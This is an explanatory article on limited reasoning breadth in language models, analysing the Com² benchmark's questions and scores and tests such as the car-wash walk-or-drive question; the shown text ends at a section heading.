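# Limited reasoning breadth in language models: why they fail on uncommon, low-prior and sudden situations

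## What do breadth and depth mean when a language model reasons?

Researchers have reported limited reasoning breadth in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model with this weakness can follow a long argument without error and still miss an unusual possibility that makes the ordinary answer wrong. Suppose someone types one evening: "The lamp in my hall just went out. I have a new bulb in the drawer, and I can't see a lit window anywhere on the street. How do I get the light back?" Changing the bulb usually fixes a dead lamp, but it won't work here because the dark street points to a power cut.

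If someone's lights are out because of a power cut, a model could correctly list every step of changing a bulb and still be no use to them. Reasoning depth is the ability to carry one line of reasoning correctly through many dependent steps. Considering the power cut at all requires breadth. In their survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, Song, Han and Goodman (2026) connect errors of this kind with what psychologists call inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a default response when the context calls for a different one. They report that models often stick to learned patterns after the context has shifted.

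### Where the usual answer comes from

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Software picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this loop to produce everything a chatbot writes.

Pre-training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit a very large body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and gives the model its broad base of information. Post-training is all the training after that. Developers show the model worked examples, reward answers that people prefer, or reward correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as maths problems.

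Many recent models also write text to work through a problem before they answer. This is called extended reasoning, slow thinking or thinking mode, and a reasoning model is one that developers have trained to do it by default. The same assessment illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning that lives up high until someone grinds it and sits dry until someone drowns it. A model without extended reasoning answered "sugar cube" and gave each line a strained reading to make it fit. A reasoning model checked a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the lines, then settled on a coffee bean. The example shows a model considering alternatives in writing, but one riddle isn't enough to establish how often the extra text helps.

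Two terms from probability recur in this research, prior and log-odds. A prior is how likely an outcome seems before the facts of the particular case are known. When a lamp goes out, a blown bulb has a high prior and a power cut has a low one. The log-odds of two options is the natural logarithm of the first option's probability divided by the second's. Zero means the two are equally likely, a positive value means the first is more likely, and +2.2 means odds of about nine to one. The measure suits language models because they already produce probabilities. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses it to score a choice between two actions, based on the probability that a model gives to each action's name as the next word, without sampling an answer.

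### Unlikely beforehand, nearly certain afterwards

Suppose that when a single lamp goes out, a blown bulb is initially fifty times as likely as a power cut to be the cause (the figures in this example are invented). The log-odds of a power cut against a blown bulb are then ln(1/50), or about −3.9.

If the power has failed, the chance of seeing no lit window on the street is high, say 90%. If only the bulb has blown, every neighbour would have to be out, asleep or sitting in the dark at the same moment, which has a chance of, say, one in 5,000. The dark street is therefore 4,500 times as probable under a power cut as under a blown bulb. Bayes's rule for updating on evidence multiplies the odds by that ratio, which means adding 8.4 on the logarithmic scale. The total is +4.5, or odds of 90 to 1 in favour of a power cut, a probability of about 99%.

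So an outcome can have a low prior and still be nearly certain once all the facts are in, and a model that answers "power cut" can have strong evidence for it. Evidence often shifts the odds this much. In the essay *Strong Evidence Is Common*, Mark Xu gives the example of an introduction. The prior odds that a given stranger is named Mark Xu are perhaps one to a million. Once the stranger gives that name, the listener would probably accept a bet at 20 to 1 that the driver's licence shows the same name, so a single remark has moved the odds by a factor of 20 million. Some remarks move the odds far less. A half-joking reply, *weak evidence is common*, gives the example of someone who denies being evil, which moves the odds by less than a factor of two because an evil person would probably deny it too. The strength of a fact as evidence depends on how much more probable it is under one explanation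 than under the other, and a model has to get that roughly right for each new case.

Breadth has to be more than a preference for unlikely answers, because the usual answer is a reasoning error only when the question contains facts that rule it out. If the facts leave the case open, the usual answer is the best one available, even when it turns out to be wrong, and a test that marks it down penalises sound judgement. In the lamp question, "change the bulb" would be good advice if the question didn't mention the dark street.

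It also helps to keep three descriptions apart, since they easily run together:

- *Uncommon* describes a situation that rarely occurs, in life or in text. Dropping an egg from a hot-air balloon is uncommon, yet the egg does exactly what everyone expects.
- *Low-prior* describes a situation whose correct outcome seems unlikely until one considers its particular facts. Power cuts happen somewhere every day, so they are hardly uncommon, but a power cut is still an unlikely explanation for one dark lamp.
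- *Sudden* is about timing: an event arrives partway through and changes what follows. A phone battery that dies in the middle of a call is sudden, and also common, and the call ends just as one would predict.

A model might handle one of these kinds of situation and fail on another. If a question is uncommon, low-prior and sudden, an error doesn't show which property caused it.

### Three abilities that go by the name of breadth

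Researchers use "breadth" to mean at least three things. In *Com²*, a benchmark of commonsense questions, Xiong, Ding and colleagues (2025) use it to mean the ability to follow a less likely course of events after something has prevented the usual one. In the lamp story, this means working out what happens after the power has failed. The researchers concluded that models "struggle with uncommon or sudden scenarios".

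*From Reasoning Depth to Reasoning Breadth* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines breadth as combining several distinct clues into one answer. Its test, MPAR-Bench, borrows the rules of the party game Just One, in which players give separate hints to a hidden word. In an invented example, the hints "queen", "honey" and "spelling" lead to "bee". "Queen" alone could mean a chess piece or a rock band, but the three hints together point to "bee". Someone in the dark hall uses the same ability when they connect the darkness with the fridge having gone quiet.

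In *Beyond Depth*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) use the word "width" for breadth. They define it as navigating several competing hypotheses by branching out, backtracking and discarding dead ends before settling on an answer. For example, someone diagnosing a lamp that won't light would treat the bulb, the fuse and the power supply as possible causes until a check ruled two of them out. They define depth as following a long chain of sequential steps without contradiction. Their benchmark, Think360, collects visual puzzles and competition problems.

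These abilities overlap, but it's easy to construct tasks that need one but not another. Combining clues can lead to a common word such as "bee", so it needn't involve anything unlikely. A logic puzzle can offer eight equally plausible opening moves, with no usual answer to resist. Thinking of the power cut may take only one clue and one alternative, with hardly any search. A poor score on one of these tasks is therefore weak evidence about the other two until someone shows that the scores are correlated.

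Two other papers use "breadth" to describe how people run a model rather than what it can do in a single answer. In *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026), breadth means spending a computing budget on sampling many different approaches, and depth means refining a few of them. In *Is Depth All You Need?* (2025), "breadth reasoning" means rewording the question in several ways and looking for agreement among the answers. Either procedure might compensate for a model's narrow reasoning, in which case a good result would reflect the model and the procedure together.

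### Why reliable steps can't rescue a missing branch

To contrast breadth with depth, consider a toy example in which the usual course of events has four steps: the person fits the new bulb, flips the switch, current reaches the lamp, and the hall lights up. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. It then gets the whole chain right with probability 0.95<sup>4</sup>, or about 81%.

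Now suppose a falling tree brings down the power line just before the third step, and the hall stays dark until engineers repair it. If the model never considers that branch, it scores zero. Raising the reliability of each step from 95% to 99% lifts the score on ordinary questions from 81% to 96% but leaves the score on these questions at zero. Multiple choice doesn't help much either. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, but a model that follows the usual branch will pick the usual outcome whenever it is an option, so it can do worse than chance.

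More generally, let *b* be the chance that the model considers the other branch and *p* the reliability of each step. If the other branch also has four steps, the score on blocked questions is *b* × *p*<sup>4</sup>. With *b* at 0.3 and *p* at 0.95, the score is 24%. Raising *p* to 0.99 increases it to only 29%, while raising *b* to 0.9 instead increases it to 73%. An average score can hide a lack of breadth. If one question in ten has a blocked branch and *b* is zero, raising *p* from 0.95 to 0.99 increases the total score from 73% to 86%, even though the model still gets every blocked question wrong.

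The 81% figure rests on the strong assumptions that step accuracy is constant, errors are independent, and the model never corrects itself. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) state these assumptions in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Under them, the probability of success after *t* steps is *p*<sup>*t*</sup>, where *p* is the accuracy of each step. This probability falls to one half after about ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, which is 14 steps at 95% accuracy and 69 at 99%.

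Their results depart from this rule. They gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, and at every turn told them which word to look up and add to a running total, so a model needed no outside knowledge or plan of its own. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, yet without extended reasoning its chance of an error-free run fell below 50% within 15 turns. Part of the reason was that earlier mistakes made later ones more likely, which the experimenters showed by planting mistakes in the earlier turns. The reasoning models of September 2025 didn't have that problem, and GPT-5 could execute more than 2,100 steps in a single turn. *LEAD* (2026) adds that errors in long tasks concentrate on a few hard steps. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks for AI agents, calls independent compounding "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". These findings are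 all relevant to the 81% but not to the zero, which follows from never considering the right branch.

The toy model also assumes that *b* and *p* can be changed independently. In a real model, the same training might change both.

### Having a fact and using it

A model that fails to consider the power cut might have the knowledge that a power cut darkens a whole street but not use it. Or it might lack that knowledge, though this seems unlikely for any model trained on a large part of the internet.

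Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested separately whether models had stored 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and whether they could recall them. To test storage, they showed a model the original passage up to the key name and asked it to supply the name. To test recall, they asked four ordinary questions about each fact, two in each direction, such as where a certain band played its first gig and which band played its first gig at that club. The model had to get all four right in most of its attempts. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without extended reasoning they failed to recall 25–33% of them. Across the 13 models tested, extended reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had stored but could not recall without it.

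The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Adding missing facts takes more data or a larger model. Calderon and colleagues suggest post-training and extended reasoning for facts that a model has stored but doesn't use.

*BrainBench* (2026), a set of brainteasers, likewise infers from wrong answers that models know everyday physical constraints but fail to activate that knowledge. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) instead trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of each of two open models to detect whether an unstated constraint applied to a question. It was right 94.5% of the time for Qwen3-14B and 88% for GPT-OSS-20B. They then copied the activity from a version of the question that stated the constraint into the model's run on the original version. This raised the log-odds of the correct answer by 6.4 in Qwen3-14B, multiplying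 the odds by about 600. In GPT-OSS-20B, the log-odds changed by only −0.07.

Questions with and without the constraint differ in wording, so a classifier could tell them apart even if the model hasn't inferred what the constraint implies. Still, the two models seem to fail in different ways, which is evidence against any single explanation of why models don't use facts they have learned.

The lamp question is also harder than the Wikipedia test in one respect. Calderon and colleagues ask for each fact directly, but in the lamp question the model has to consider what an unlit street means without being asked.

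## Where does the finding of limited breadth come from, and how strong is it?

The finding comes from a gap between two scores on Com², a benchmark that Xiong and colleagues presented at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, picked the right long-term outcome of an event 81% of the time. When a question added an event that blocked the usual outcome, it was right only 32% of the time, and none of the other 15 models scored above 34%.

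The models may have overlooked what the added event made possible. The benchmark's answers may also be less reliable than they look, in which case part of the gap comes from the benchmark rather than the models. We need to know how Xiong and colleagues made the questions to judge between these explanations.

### Causal event graphs and interventions

A causal event graph is a diagram of events with arrows from causes to effects. One graph in the paper starts with human activity, which leads to carbon emissions and eventually to flooding. The arrows never form a loop, so no event can be its own cause.

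Xiong and colleagues used these graphs because commonsense questions rarely have an answer everyone accepts. Unlike a maths problem, a question such as "what will come of this in the long run?" usually has no provable solution. With a graph, a question writer can at least treat the most likely outcome in it as the assumed truth. The writer can also alter a situation in a controlled way, by cutting an arrow or adding an event.

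In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causality, such an alteration is called an intervention. An intervention, written do(*X*), sets one event from outside, regardless of its normal causes, and lets the consequences follow. In the paper's example, pressure leads people to smoke, and smoking leads to lung cancer. Learning that someone doesn't smoke is weak evidence that they are under less pressure, so *P*(pressure | no smoking) is lower than *P*(pressure). But forcing someone to stop smoking is no evidence about their pressure, so *P*(pressure | do(no smoking)) equals *P*(pressure).

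For events further down the chain, the distinction can disappear. If pressure affects lung cancer only through smoking, then a non-smoker's risk is the same whether they never wanted to smoke or somebody stopped them. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner*, call questions like this "causally naive", because ordinary conditional probabilities are enough to answer them. They generated questions by computer from random causal graphs, and before screening, 57.9% of those about interventions and counterfactuals were naive.

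Com²'s Intervention questions ask only about the effects of an added event, so many of them are probably naive in this sense too. This doesn't weaken them as a test of breadth, because breadth is the ability to notice the added event and work out what it changes, which requires no causal mathematics.

### How the questions came about

Xiong and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper version of GPT-4o, for most of the writing. They gave it sample events from a published graph of causes and asked for new abstract events, which aren't tied to a time or place (such as swimming in the sea), and new concrete events, which really happened (such as the Normandy landings of 1944).

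GPT-4o-mini then extended each event into a chain of five events joined by four causal links. The prompt for the simplest task asked for a chain that is common in real life, with enough time between its first and last events that a reader couldn't guess the ending from the beginning. Xiong and colleagues altered the chains in different ways to get five tasks, with 500 questions each:

| Task | What the question asks | Answer counted as right | Range across 16 models | GPT-4o |
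|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The long-term outcome of an event | The end of the usual chain | 68–84% | 80.6% |
| Decision | How to prevent a bad outcome | Every measure that would work | 12–68% | 66.4% |
| Transition | The long-term outcome, with the end of a faulty chain among the options | The end of the sound chain | 36–50% | 48.4% |
| Intervention | The long-term outcome after an added event blocks the usual chain | The end of a less likely chain | 24–34% | 32.2% |
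| Counterfactual | What would have followed if a past event had been different | The end of the chain from the changed event | 47–73% | 68.8% |

Transition needs explaining, because a chain can go wrong even when every link sounds reasonable. In the paper's example, the faulty chain goes from swimming in the sea to swallowing salt water to dehydration. Salt water does dehydrate people, but a swimmer normally swallows far too little for that. The correct chain goes from the swim to feeling refreshed to "better sleep", which is the right answer.

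Decision differs from the other four tasks because a question can have several right answers. A model's score is the fraction of them that it selects, but a single wrong selection reduces the score to zero. If three options would work, a model that selects two of them gets 0.67, while one that selects all three plus an option that wouldn't work gets zero. This rule may explain why Gemma2-9B scored 12% on Decision and the larger Gemma2-27B scored 60%, when the two were within four points of each other on the other tasks. Decision scores are therefore a poor guide to performance on the other tasks.

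In the paper's diagram of the Intervention task, the usual chain of events leads from pressure to success. An intervention cuts that chain, and a less likely one leads through avoidance to breakdown. In an invented example, the usual chain is that an employee under pressure to deliver a project prepares hard, improves, impresses their manager and succeeds. The intervention in the question is that the company has cancelled the training the employee was relying on. In the less likely chain, the employee starts avoiding the work, falls behind, loses sleep and breaks down.

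The model sees the pressure, the cancelled training and a list of possible long-term outcomes, but neither chain. It writes out its reasoning and then chooses an outcome. The right answer is "breakdown". All the other options are distractors, which are wrong answers meant to tempt the model, including "success", the end of the blocked chain.

### How far sampling error could explain the gap

GPT-4o answered 161 of the 500 Intervention questions correctly, or 32.2%. The standard error of that proportion is √(0.322 × 0.678 / 500), or 2.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 4 points, so the score is consistent with an underlying rate between 28% and 36%.

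The examples printed in the paper have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-4o did only slightly better than that. By the same calculation, 13 of the 16 models beat guessing, all except LLaMA-3.2-1B and the two Gemma2 models. GPT-4o's score fell 48 points, give or take 5, from Direct to Intervention, which is too large a drop for sampling error to explain.

Sampling error could easily account for the ranking of the models, though. Qwen2-7B came first on Intervention with 34.0%, which is within the margin of error of GPT-4o's score. The Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters scored 32.8%, 31.8% and 33.8%. The five reasoning models in the study, including OpenAI's o1-mini, scored between 30% and 32%.

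Tests rarely show so little difference between weak and strong models. Larger models may share the weakness, or many of the test's answers may be wrong or arbitrary, in which case greater ability wouldn't help. But the scores are nearly as flat on the other tasks. LLaMA-3.2-3B, a model small enough to run on a phone, slightly outscored GPT-4o on both Direct and Counterfactual. So the flatness seems to extend across the whole main set, and it isn't evidence against the Intervention questions in particular.

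### From the scores to a diagnosis

Xiong and colleagues interpreted the results in terms of depth and breadth. A Direct question requires a model to follow only one causal chain, and the high scores on these questions suggested to them that depth might be satisfactory. They took the much lower Transition scores as a sign that models have trouble with long causal dependencies, and the low Intervention scores as evidence of limited breadth. In the abstract, they combine these findings and report that models struggle with both depth and breadth.

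Direct, Decision, Transition and Intervention all start from the abstract events, so the drop from Direct to Intervention is unlikely to come from harder subject matter.

If limited breadth causes the errors, models should overlook the added event and choose the end of the usual chain, such as "success" in the example about pressure. Mistakes spread evenly over the wrong options would more likely come from some other kind of confusion. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases, because it counts only right answers.

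The Transition results make the diagnosis harder to accept as it stands. In that task, the right answer is the ordinary outcome (better sleep) and the distractor is the far-fetched one (dehydration). The best model got almost exactly half of these questions wrong, and the others got more than half wrong. If models mostly chose the distractor in both tasks, they were too willing to believe an odd chain of events in Transition and not willing enough in the other task, a pattern that a general bias toward the usual answer wouldn't produce.

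A simpler description of the results is that models did worse on tasks where a distractor came from the end of a second, fully developed causal chain. Xiong and colleagues used such a distractor in Transition and Intervention, but their descriptions of Direct and Counterfactual mention only added distractors, not ones from a second chain. The 16 models averaged 46% on Transition and 31% on Intervention, against 79% on Direct and 68% on Counterfactual. It is fair to test whether models can resist such a distractor, and this is arguably the whole point of Intervention questions. But the gap between Direct and Intervention then mixes the effect of the added event with the effect of a stronger distractor. Putting the same distractor into both versions of a question would separate the two.

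### Is the right answer the most plausible one?

Two opposite assumptions can explain GPT-4o's 32.2% accuracy equally well. The first is that the benchmark's answer key is entirely correct, and that GPT-4o is as accurate as on Direct questions (80.6%) when it considers the new branch and always wrong when it doesn't. It would then be considering the branch in 0.322/0.806, or about 40%, of the questions.

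Now suppose that GPT-4o never overlooks the branch and picks the most plausible option with the same 80.6% accuracy, but the benchmark's answer is sometimes a different option. Then the benchmark's answer is the most plausible one in about 40% of questions. The truth could lie anywhere between these extremes, so the quality of the benchmark's answers matters a great deal.

The answers that Xiong and colleagues counted as correct may be unreliable. They told the models to choose the most plausible option, but took the correct answer from a chain of events that they had asked GPT-4o-mini to make less likely than the usual one. That answer is the most plausible only if the added event makes the usual ending less likely than the unusual one.

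Bayes's rule shows how much that takes. Suppose an employee under pressure is initially ten times as likely to succeed as to break down, and companies cancel the training in 5% of the cases that end in success and 20% of those that end in breakdown (these figures are also invented). Cancelled training is then four times as likely in cases that end in breakdown, so it cuts the odds of success from 10 to 1 to 2.5 to 1. Success is still the more likely outcome, so a model that answered "success" would have reasoned correctly but been marked wrong. A benchmark of this kind needs added events about as decisive as the dark street in the lamp example.

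The paper's opening example isn't clearly decisive. The question is about the long-term effect of playing basketball with a calcium deficiency. The usual answer is stronger bones, while the paper's preferred answer is injuries and a weakened body. Which is right depends largely on how severe the deficiency is, how often the person plays and whether they get treatment, and the question includes none of these details. With a mild deficiency, the exercise might well do more good than harm. A calcium deficiency is also an ongoing condition, so the example is about an unstated complication of exercise more than a sudden event.

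GPT-4o-mini's own result fits this worry. It wrote the chains behind these questions, yet when it took the test it agreed with the benchmark on only 31.4% of the Intervention questions, compared with 83.2% of the Direct ones. This is possible without contradiction because writing an unlikely chain on request is a different task from judging which outcome is most plausible. GPT-4o-mini may have overlooked the added event when answering, as any other model might. Still, on most Intervention questions, the benchmark's answer differs from the one that even its own writer chose as most plausible.

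#### A conflict in the instructions

Another problem is that the prompt Xiong and colleagues printed for generating Intervention chains conflicts with their description of the task. They ask GPT-4o-mini for a likely chain and a less likely one, both starting from the same event, and require that "the tail event should be the same", so both chains should also end with the same event. But in their description, the end of one chain is the right answer and the end of the other is a distractor. If the endings were identical, the same option would be both right and wrong.

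The task diagram shows different endings, success and breakdown, so the printed prompt may be an early version, or a later step may have changed one ending. The scores also suggest that the endings usually differ in some way. If the usual ending were the right answer, a model could ignore the added event and still score around 80%, as it does on Direct.

A more awkward possibility is that some questions contain the same ending twice in slightly different words. A model that understood such a question perfectly would still have to guess between the two. If every question were like that, a model as accurate as GPT-4o is on Direct would score about 40%, not very far above GPT-4o's actual score. There's no direct evidence that this happened often. Xiong and colleagues released their data, so anyone could check by counting near-duplicate options.

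The prompt doesn't mention a blocking event either. According to the paper, Xiong and colleagues first cut the usual chain and then had GPT-4o-mini write the alternative. The only requirement in the printed prompt is that the second chain be less likely than the first. A chain can meet that requirement without being a consequence of the added event. Fine-tuning on similar questions raised the Intervention scores, so the answers must follow some learnable pattern, but that pattern could be "choose the less likely ending".

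#### What people made of the questions

Xiong and colleagues had people check the benchmark. These annotators averaged 92% on the five main tasks and 90% on the harder set. Both scores are far above any model's, but the annotators saw the causal graph for each question and the models didn't. On an Intervention question, the graph shows the usual chain cut and the alternative intact, so a person can read off the ending of the intact chain. The check is good evidence that the answers match the graphs, but it isn't evidence that people would choose those answers from the question alone.

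The 92% is also an average. If each task had the same number of questions, the annotators could have averaged 92% by scoring 100% on four tasks and 60% on Intervention. Such an extreme split is unlikely, but the average alone doesn't rule it out.

Other benchmarks give some idea of how often a benchmark's own answers go wrong. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2024) collected 5,000 independent plausibility ratings of the answer options for 250 questions from two commonsense benchmarks. For more than 20% of the questions, the option rated most plausible wasn't the benchmark's answer. When the researchers read those questions, they found more ambiguity and more options that didn't fit the question. Language models also scored poorly on them.

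Even benchmark questions with calculable answers can be faulty. Dai and colleagues read 50 questions from each of two causal benchmarks, CLadder and CaLM, in which the answer is supposed to follow from stated probabilities. They found faults in eight of the CLadder questions and four of the CaLM questions. One faulty question asked about an effect passing through an intermediate cause but gave no probabilities involving that cause.

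Suppose Com²'s Intervention questions had the fault rate that Palta and colleagues found, about 20%, and GPT-4o was marked wrong on every faulty question. Its score would fall from about 81% to about 65%, still twice its actual score. To explain the whole gap, about 60% of the benchmark's answers would have to be wrong, which seems high for ordinary carelessness. But Com² took its answers from deliberately unlikely chains, and the benchmarks in that study didn't, so its fault rate may be different. Faulty answers probably explain part of the gap, but nobody can say how much until people rate the Intervention options without seeing the graphs.

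When Dai and colleagues used Com² to test their own models in 2026, they kept only the Counterfactual and Decision questions, 991 in all, after what they describe as a quality inspection, because the answers were easier to verify. They dropped Direct and Transition along with Intervention, so the decision doesn't single out the Intervention questions as bad. But their newer results, with F1 scores (a measure of accuracy that also penalises wrong selections) of 73% to 80% for unmodified open models, don't cover Intervention, the task behind the breadth finding.

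### Why the Counterfactual questions went better

GPT-4o scored 68.8% on the Counterfactual questions, which ask about worlds that never existed. This was more than twice its Intervention score. In the paper's example, the Normandy landings led to the liberation of France and eventually to the creation of the United Nations. Without the landings, the chain leads to a stalemate and then to the correct answer, "longer war". If models simply couldn't leave the usual course of events, they should have done badly on these questions too.

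The result surprised Xiong and colleagues because counterfactual questions should, in theory, be the hardest. They are at the top of Pearl's three-rung ladder of causal questions, above intervention and association, which concerns which things tend to occur together. Xiong and colleagues suggest that models pick up enough skill at hypothetical reasoning from pre-training to explain the result, which is plausible given how much people write about what might have been.

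But a question can mention a counterfactual without requiring top-rung reasoning. In the full procedure, one infers the background conditions from what really happened, changes the event, then predicts the result under those same conditions. For the Normandy landings, one would estimate how strong each side was in 1944 from the actual course of the war. A reader can reach "longer war" just by imagining what tends to happen when an invasion doesn't take place. Dai and colleagues found that such shortcuts matter on their computer-generated questions, where Qwen3-8B answered 29.3% of the naive ones correctly and 17.1% of the others. They didn't measure how many of Com²'s Counterfactual questions allow a shortcut, but the Normandy example seems to.

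The wording may also help. "What if the landings had never happened?" explicitly rules out the normal course of events. In an Intervention question, the added event sits among the other details, and the reader has to realise that it blocks something. On this account, models can follow an unusual branch reasonably well once they know there is one, but they don't habitually check whether an ordinary-looking question contains a reason to leave the usual branch. That would be a narrower weakness than an inability to reason about uncommon situations, and more like failing to use a fact the model already has.

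Two other differences between the tasks could produce the same result. Xiong and colleagues made the end of the usual chain a distractor in Intervention questions, but they describe no such requirement for the Counterfactual task. A model may have done better on Counterfactual questions because "creation of the United Nations" wasn't one of the options. The second difference is that the paper describes the second chain as less probable than the first only for Intervention. The Counterfactual answer is whatever GPT-4o-mini predicted would follow from the changed event, so it's more likely to be the outcome that a model rates as most plausible.

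The wording explanation would be easy to test. Researchers could add a sentence to each Intervention question stating that the usual outcome is no longer possible, and leave the options unchanged. A large rise in scores would suggest that models had failed to notice that the usual outcome was ruled out. If scores barely moved, the models either can't work out what would happen instead or disagree with the answers for some other reason.

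### The detective stories

Xiong and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,254 questions from detective fiction. They started from a collection of more than 400 stories in which scholars had marked the key clue and the evidence. ChatGPT extracted each story's criminal or criminals and summarised what every character did. The set has 418 questions for each of three tasks, again called Decision, Intervention and Counterfactual.

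These Intervention questions come from a set designed to be harder than the main one, but all 16 models did better on them than on the main Intervention task. Scores ranged from 28% to 58%, and GPT-4o scored 56.1%, up from 32.2% on the main set. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised the stories, including who did it, during pre-training.

It is reasonable to suspect that models remember the answers. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes a separate benchmark, WHODUNIT, in which models name the culprit in published mysteries by writers such as Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle. GPT-4o got 84% right, and replacing the characters' names lowered its performance by only about 1–3%. The small drop shows that GPT-4o didn't depend much on linking a familiar name to a familiar crime, but it could still have recognised well-known plots instead of solving the mysteries. Comparing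 its results on famous and forgotten stories would be a better test of how much it relied on memory.

Another explanation, which doesn't involve memory, is that the two Intervention tasks have little in common apart from the name. For the detective version, Xiong and colleagues removed the key clue from the summary, added it back in the question, and asked who committed the crime, with other suspects as the wrong options. The clue changes what the reader should believe about a crime that has already happened, but it doesn't block or redirect events. In Pearl's terms it is an observation, which belongs on the bottom rung of the ladder. The task also requires a different kind of breadth, the ability to combine several clues into one answer, which MPAR-Bench tests. The right answer comes from the story and doesn't have to be unlikely. Higher scores on this task therefore neither support nor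 undermine the finding about sudden events.

The answers in this set can also be disputed. One of the paper's printed examples is Conan Doyle's "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer, John Straker, is found dead. Sherlock Holmes works out that Straker had taken the horse out at night to lame it for money, and that it killed him with a kick to the head. A neighbouring trainer then hid the horse. "Who is the criminal?" has at least two defensible answers, depending on which wrong the question is about. A model trained on many copies of the story could have learned every detail of the plot and still give a different answer from the one ChatGPT extracted.

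## Do models notice an unstated fact that overturns the usual answer?

Breadth is easier to test with questions whose answers hardly anyone disputes, and one of these spread across social media in February 2026. A Mastodon user named Kévin told Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral that he wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four recommended walking (Jo, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, 2026), but he should drive because the car has to be at the car wash.

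The short distance is a salient cue, a prominent detail that suggests the usual answer. The need to have the car at the car wash is an unstated constraint, a fact the question doesn't spell out but that decides which answer works. "Drive" has a low prior as advice for a 50-metre trip, but it becomes the only sensible advice once one considers the trip's purpose. The situation itself is neither uncommon nor sudden, since people drive to car washes every day.

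### One question, 53 models

Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, put the question to 53 models through Opper, which sells access to many models. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 models chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked every model the question ten times, and only five were right each time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Another 15 were right some of the time, including GPT-5 with seven out of ten, and the other 33 were never right.

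Ten correct answers in a row are strong evidence against guessing, because a model that picked at random would get all ten right about once in 1,000 attempts. They are weaker evidence that the model is always right, because a model that is right 90% of the time would still get all ten about 35% of the time.

The written reasons show that a model can give the right answer without noticing the constraint. On the first try, Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" because walking burns calories and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the ten later runs, it made the same argument but chose "walk" every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that the car might have to go into the car wash but still recommended walking.

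Rapidata, a company that collects human feedback online, gave 10,000 people the same two options, and 71.5% correctly chose "drive". Only seven of the 53 models did better. Careless clicking probably explains some of the errors, but someone who clicks at random is right half the time, so 57% of the participants would have had to click at random to account for all of them. Many people probably read the question and made the same mistake as the models.

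Some newer models still get the question wrong. In a later, undated poll, Opper's *I want to wash my car*, 36 of 49 models chose walking. On 3 May 2026, the blogger chorrocks tried a 100-foot version in ordinary consumer apps (*The Carwash Test, Part II*), and 21 of 51 runs failed. Claude Opus 4.7 answered correctly, GPT-5.5 did so only with extended reasoning on, and Grok 4.3 failed in its default mode but passed in two others. Each setting was run only once, so any of these results could be luck. By May, some developers' training data may also have included discussions of the question.

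### The constraint as one consideration among several

A single question can't show what a model's answer depends on. For *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues varied the distance to find out. They used seven open models, which researchers can run on their own computers and whose exact probabilities they can read. After each question they added the word "Final:" and scored the model's choice by the log-odds of "walk" against "drive" as the next word:

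*s* = ln(*P*(walk) / *P*(drive))

A positive score favours walking. With the car wash 100 metres away, six of the seven models favoured walking in all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from +2.2 (odds of nine to one) to +13.8 (about a million to one). The seventh, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, averaged −2.4, which favours driving.

Li and colleagues then moved the car wash to 14 distances between 10 metres and 100 kilometres. For comparison, they asked about going out for coffee at the same distances, an errand that doesn't require a car. If a model treated the constraint as decisive, its car-wash score would be negative at every distance, however strongly it favoured walking to a nearby coffee shop. The scores followed a different pattern, roughly:

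*s*<sub>car wash</sub>(*d*) ≈ *s*<sub>coffee</sub>(*d*) + *δ*

Here *d* is the distance and *δ* is a negative number that stays about the same at every distance. All seven models favoured walking less as the distance grew, and the curves for the two errands were similar, with a correlation of 0.80 to 0.97. Needing the car lowered the whole curve by 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model, but the answer still depended on the distance.

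At 10 metres, Qwen3-32B scored +8.4 for coffee and +4.9 for the car wash. The constraint cut its odds of walking by a factor of 33, from about 4,400 to 1 down to 134 to 1, but the model still strongly favoured walking. The shortest tested distance at which it favoured driving was 2 kilometres. GPT-OSS-120B scored +0.9 for coffee and −2.1 for the car wash. The constraint cut its odds of walking by a factor of 20, less than for Qwen3-32B, but it got the right answer because it barely favoured walking in the first place.

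At 10 kilometres, the distance and the need to bring the car are both good reasons to drive, so a model can reasonably be more confident in the answer. A falling curve is therefore not a mistake in itself. The model's mistake is failing to treat the need to bring the car as a sufficient reason to drive at 10 metres.

Models can still follow a strong enough constraint at every setting of the cue. In another sweep, Li and colleagues varied the price at a cheaper business that didn't offer the service the customer needed. Five of six models chose correctly at every price from $0 to $500.

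All these scores measure which answer a model leans towards before it has written anything, so a user might get a different answer. For example, GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving to the car wash even at 10 metres, but in Wunderlich's test, where it also had to give a reason, it chose "drive" only once in ten runs.

### Which constraints models miss

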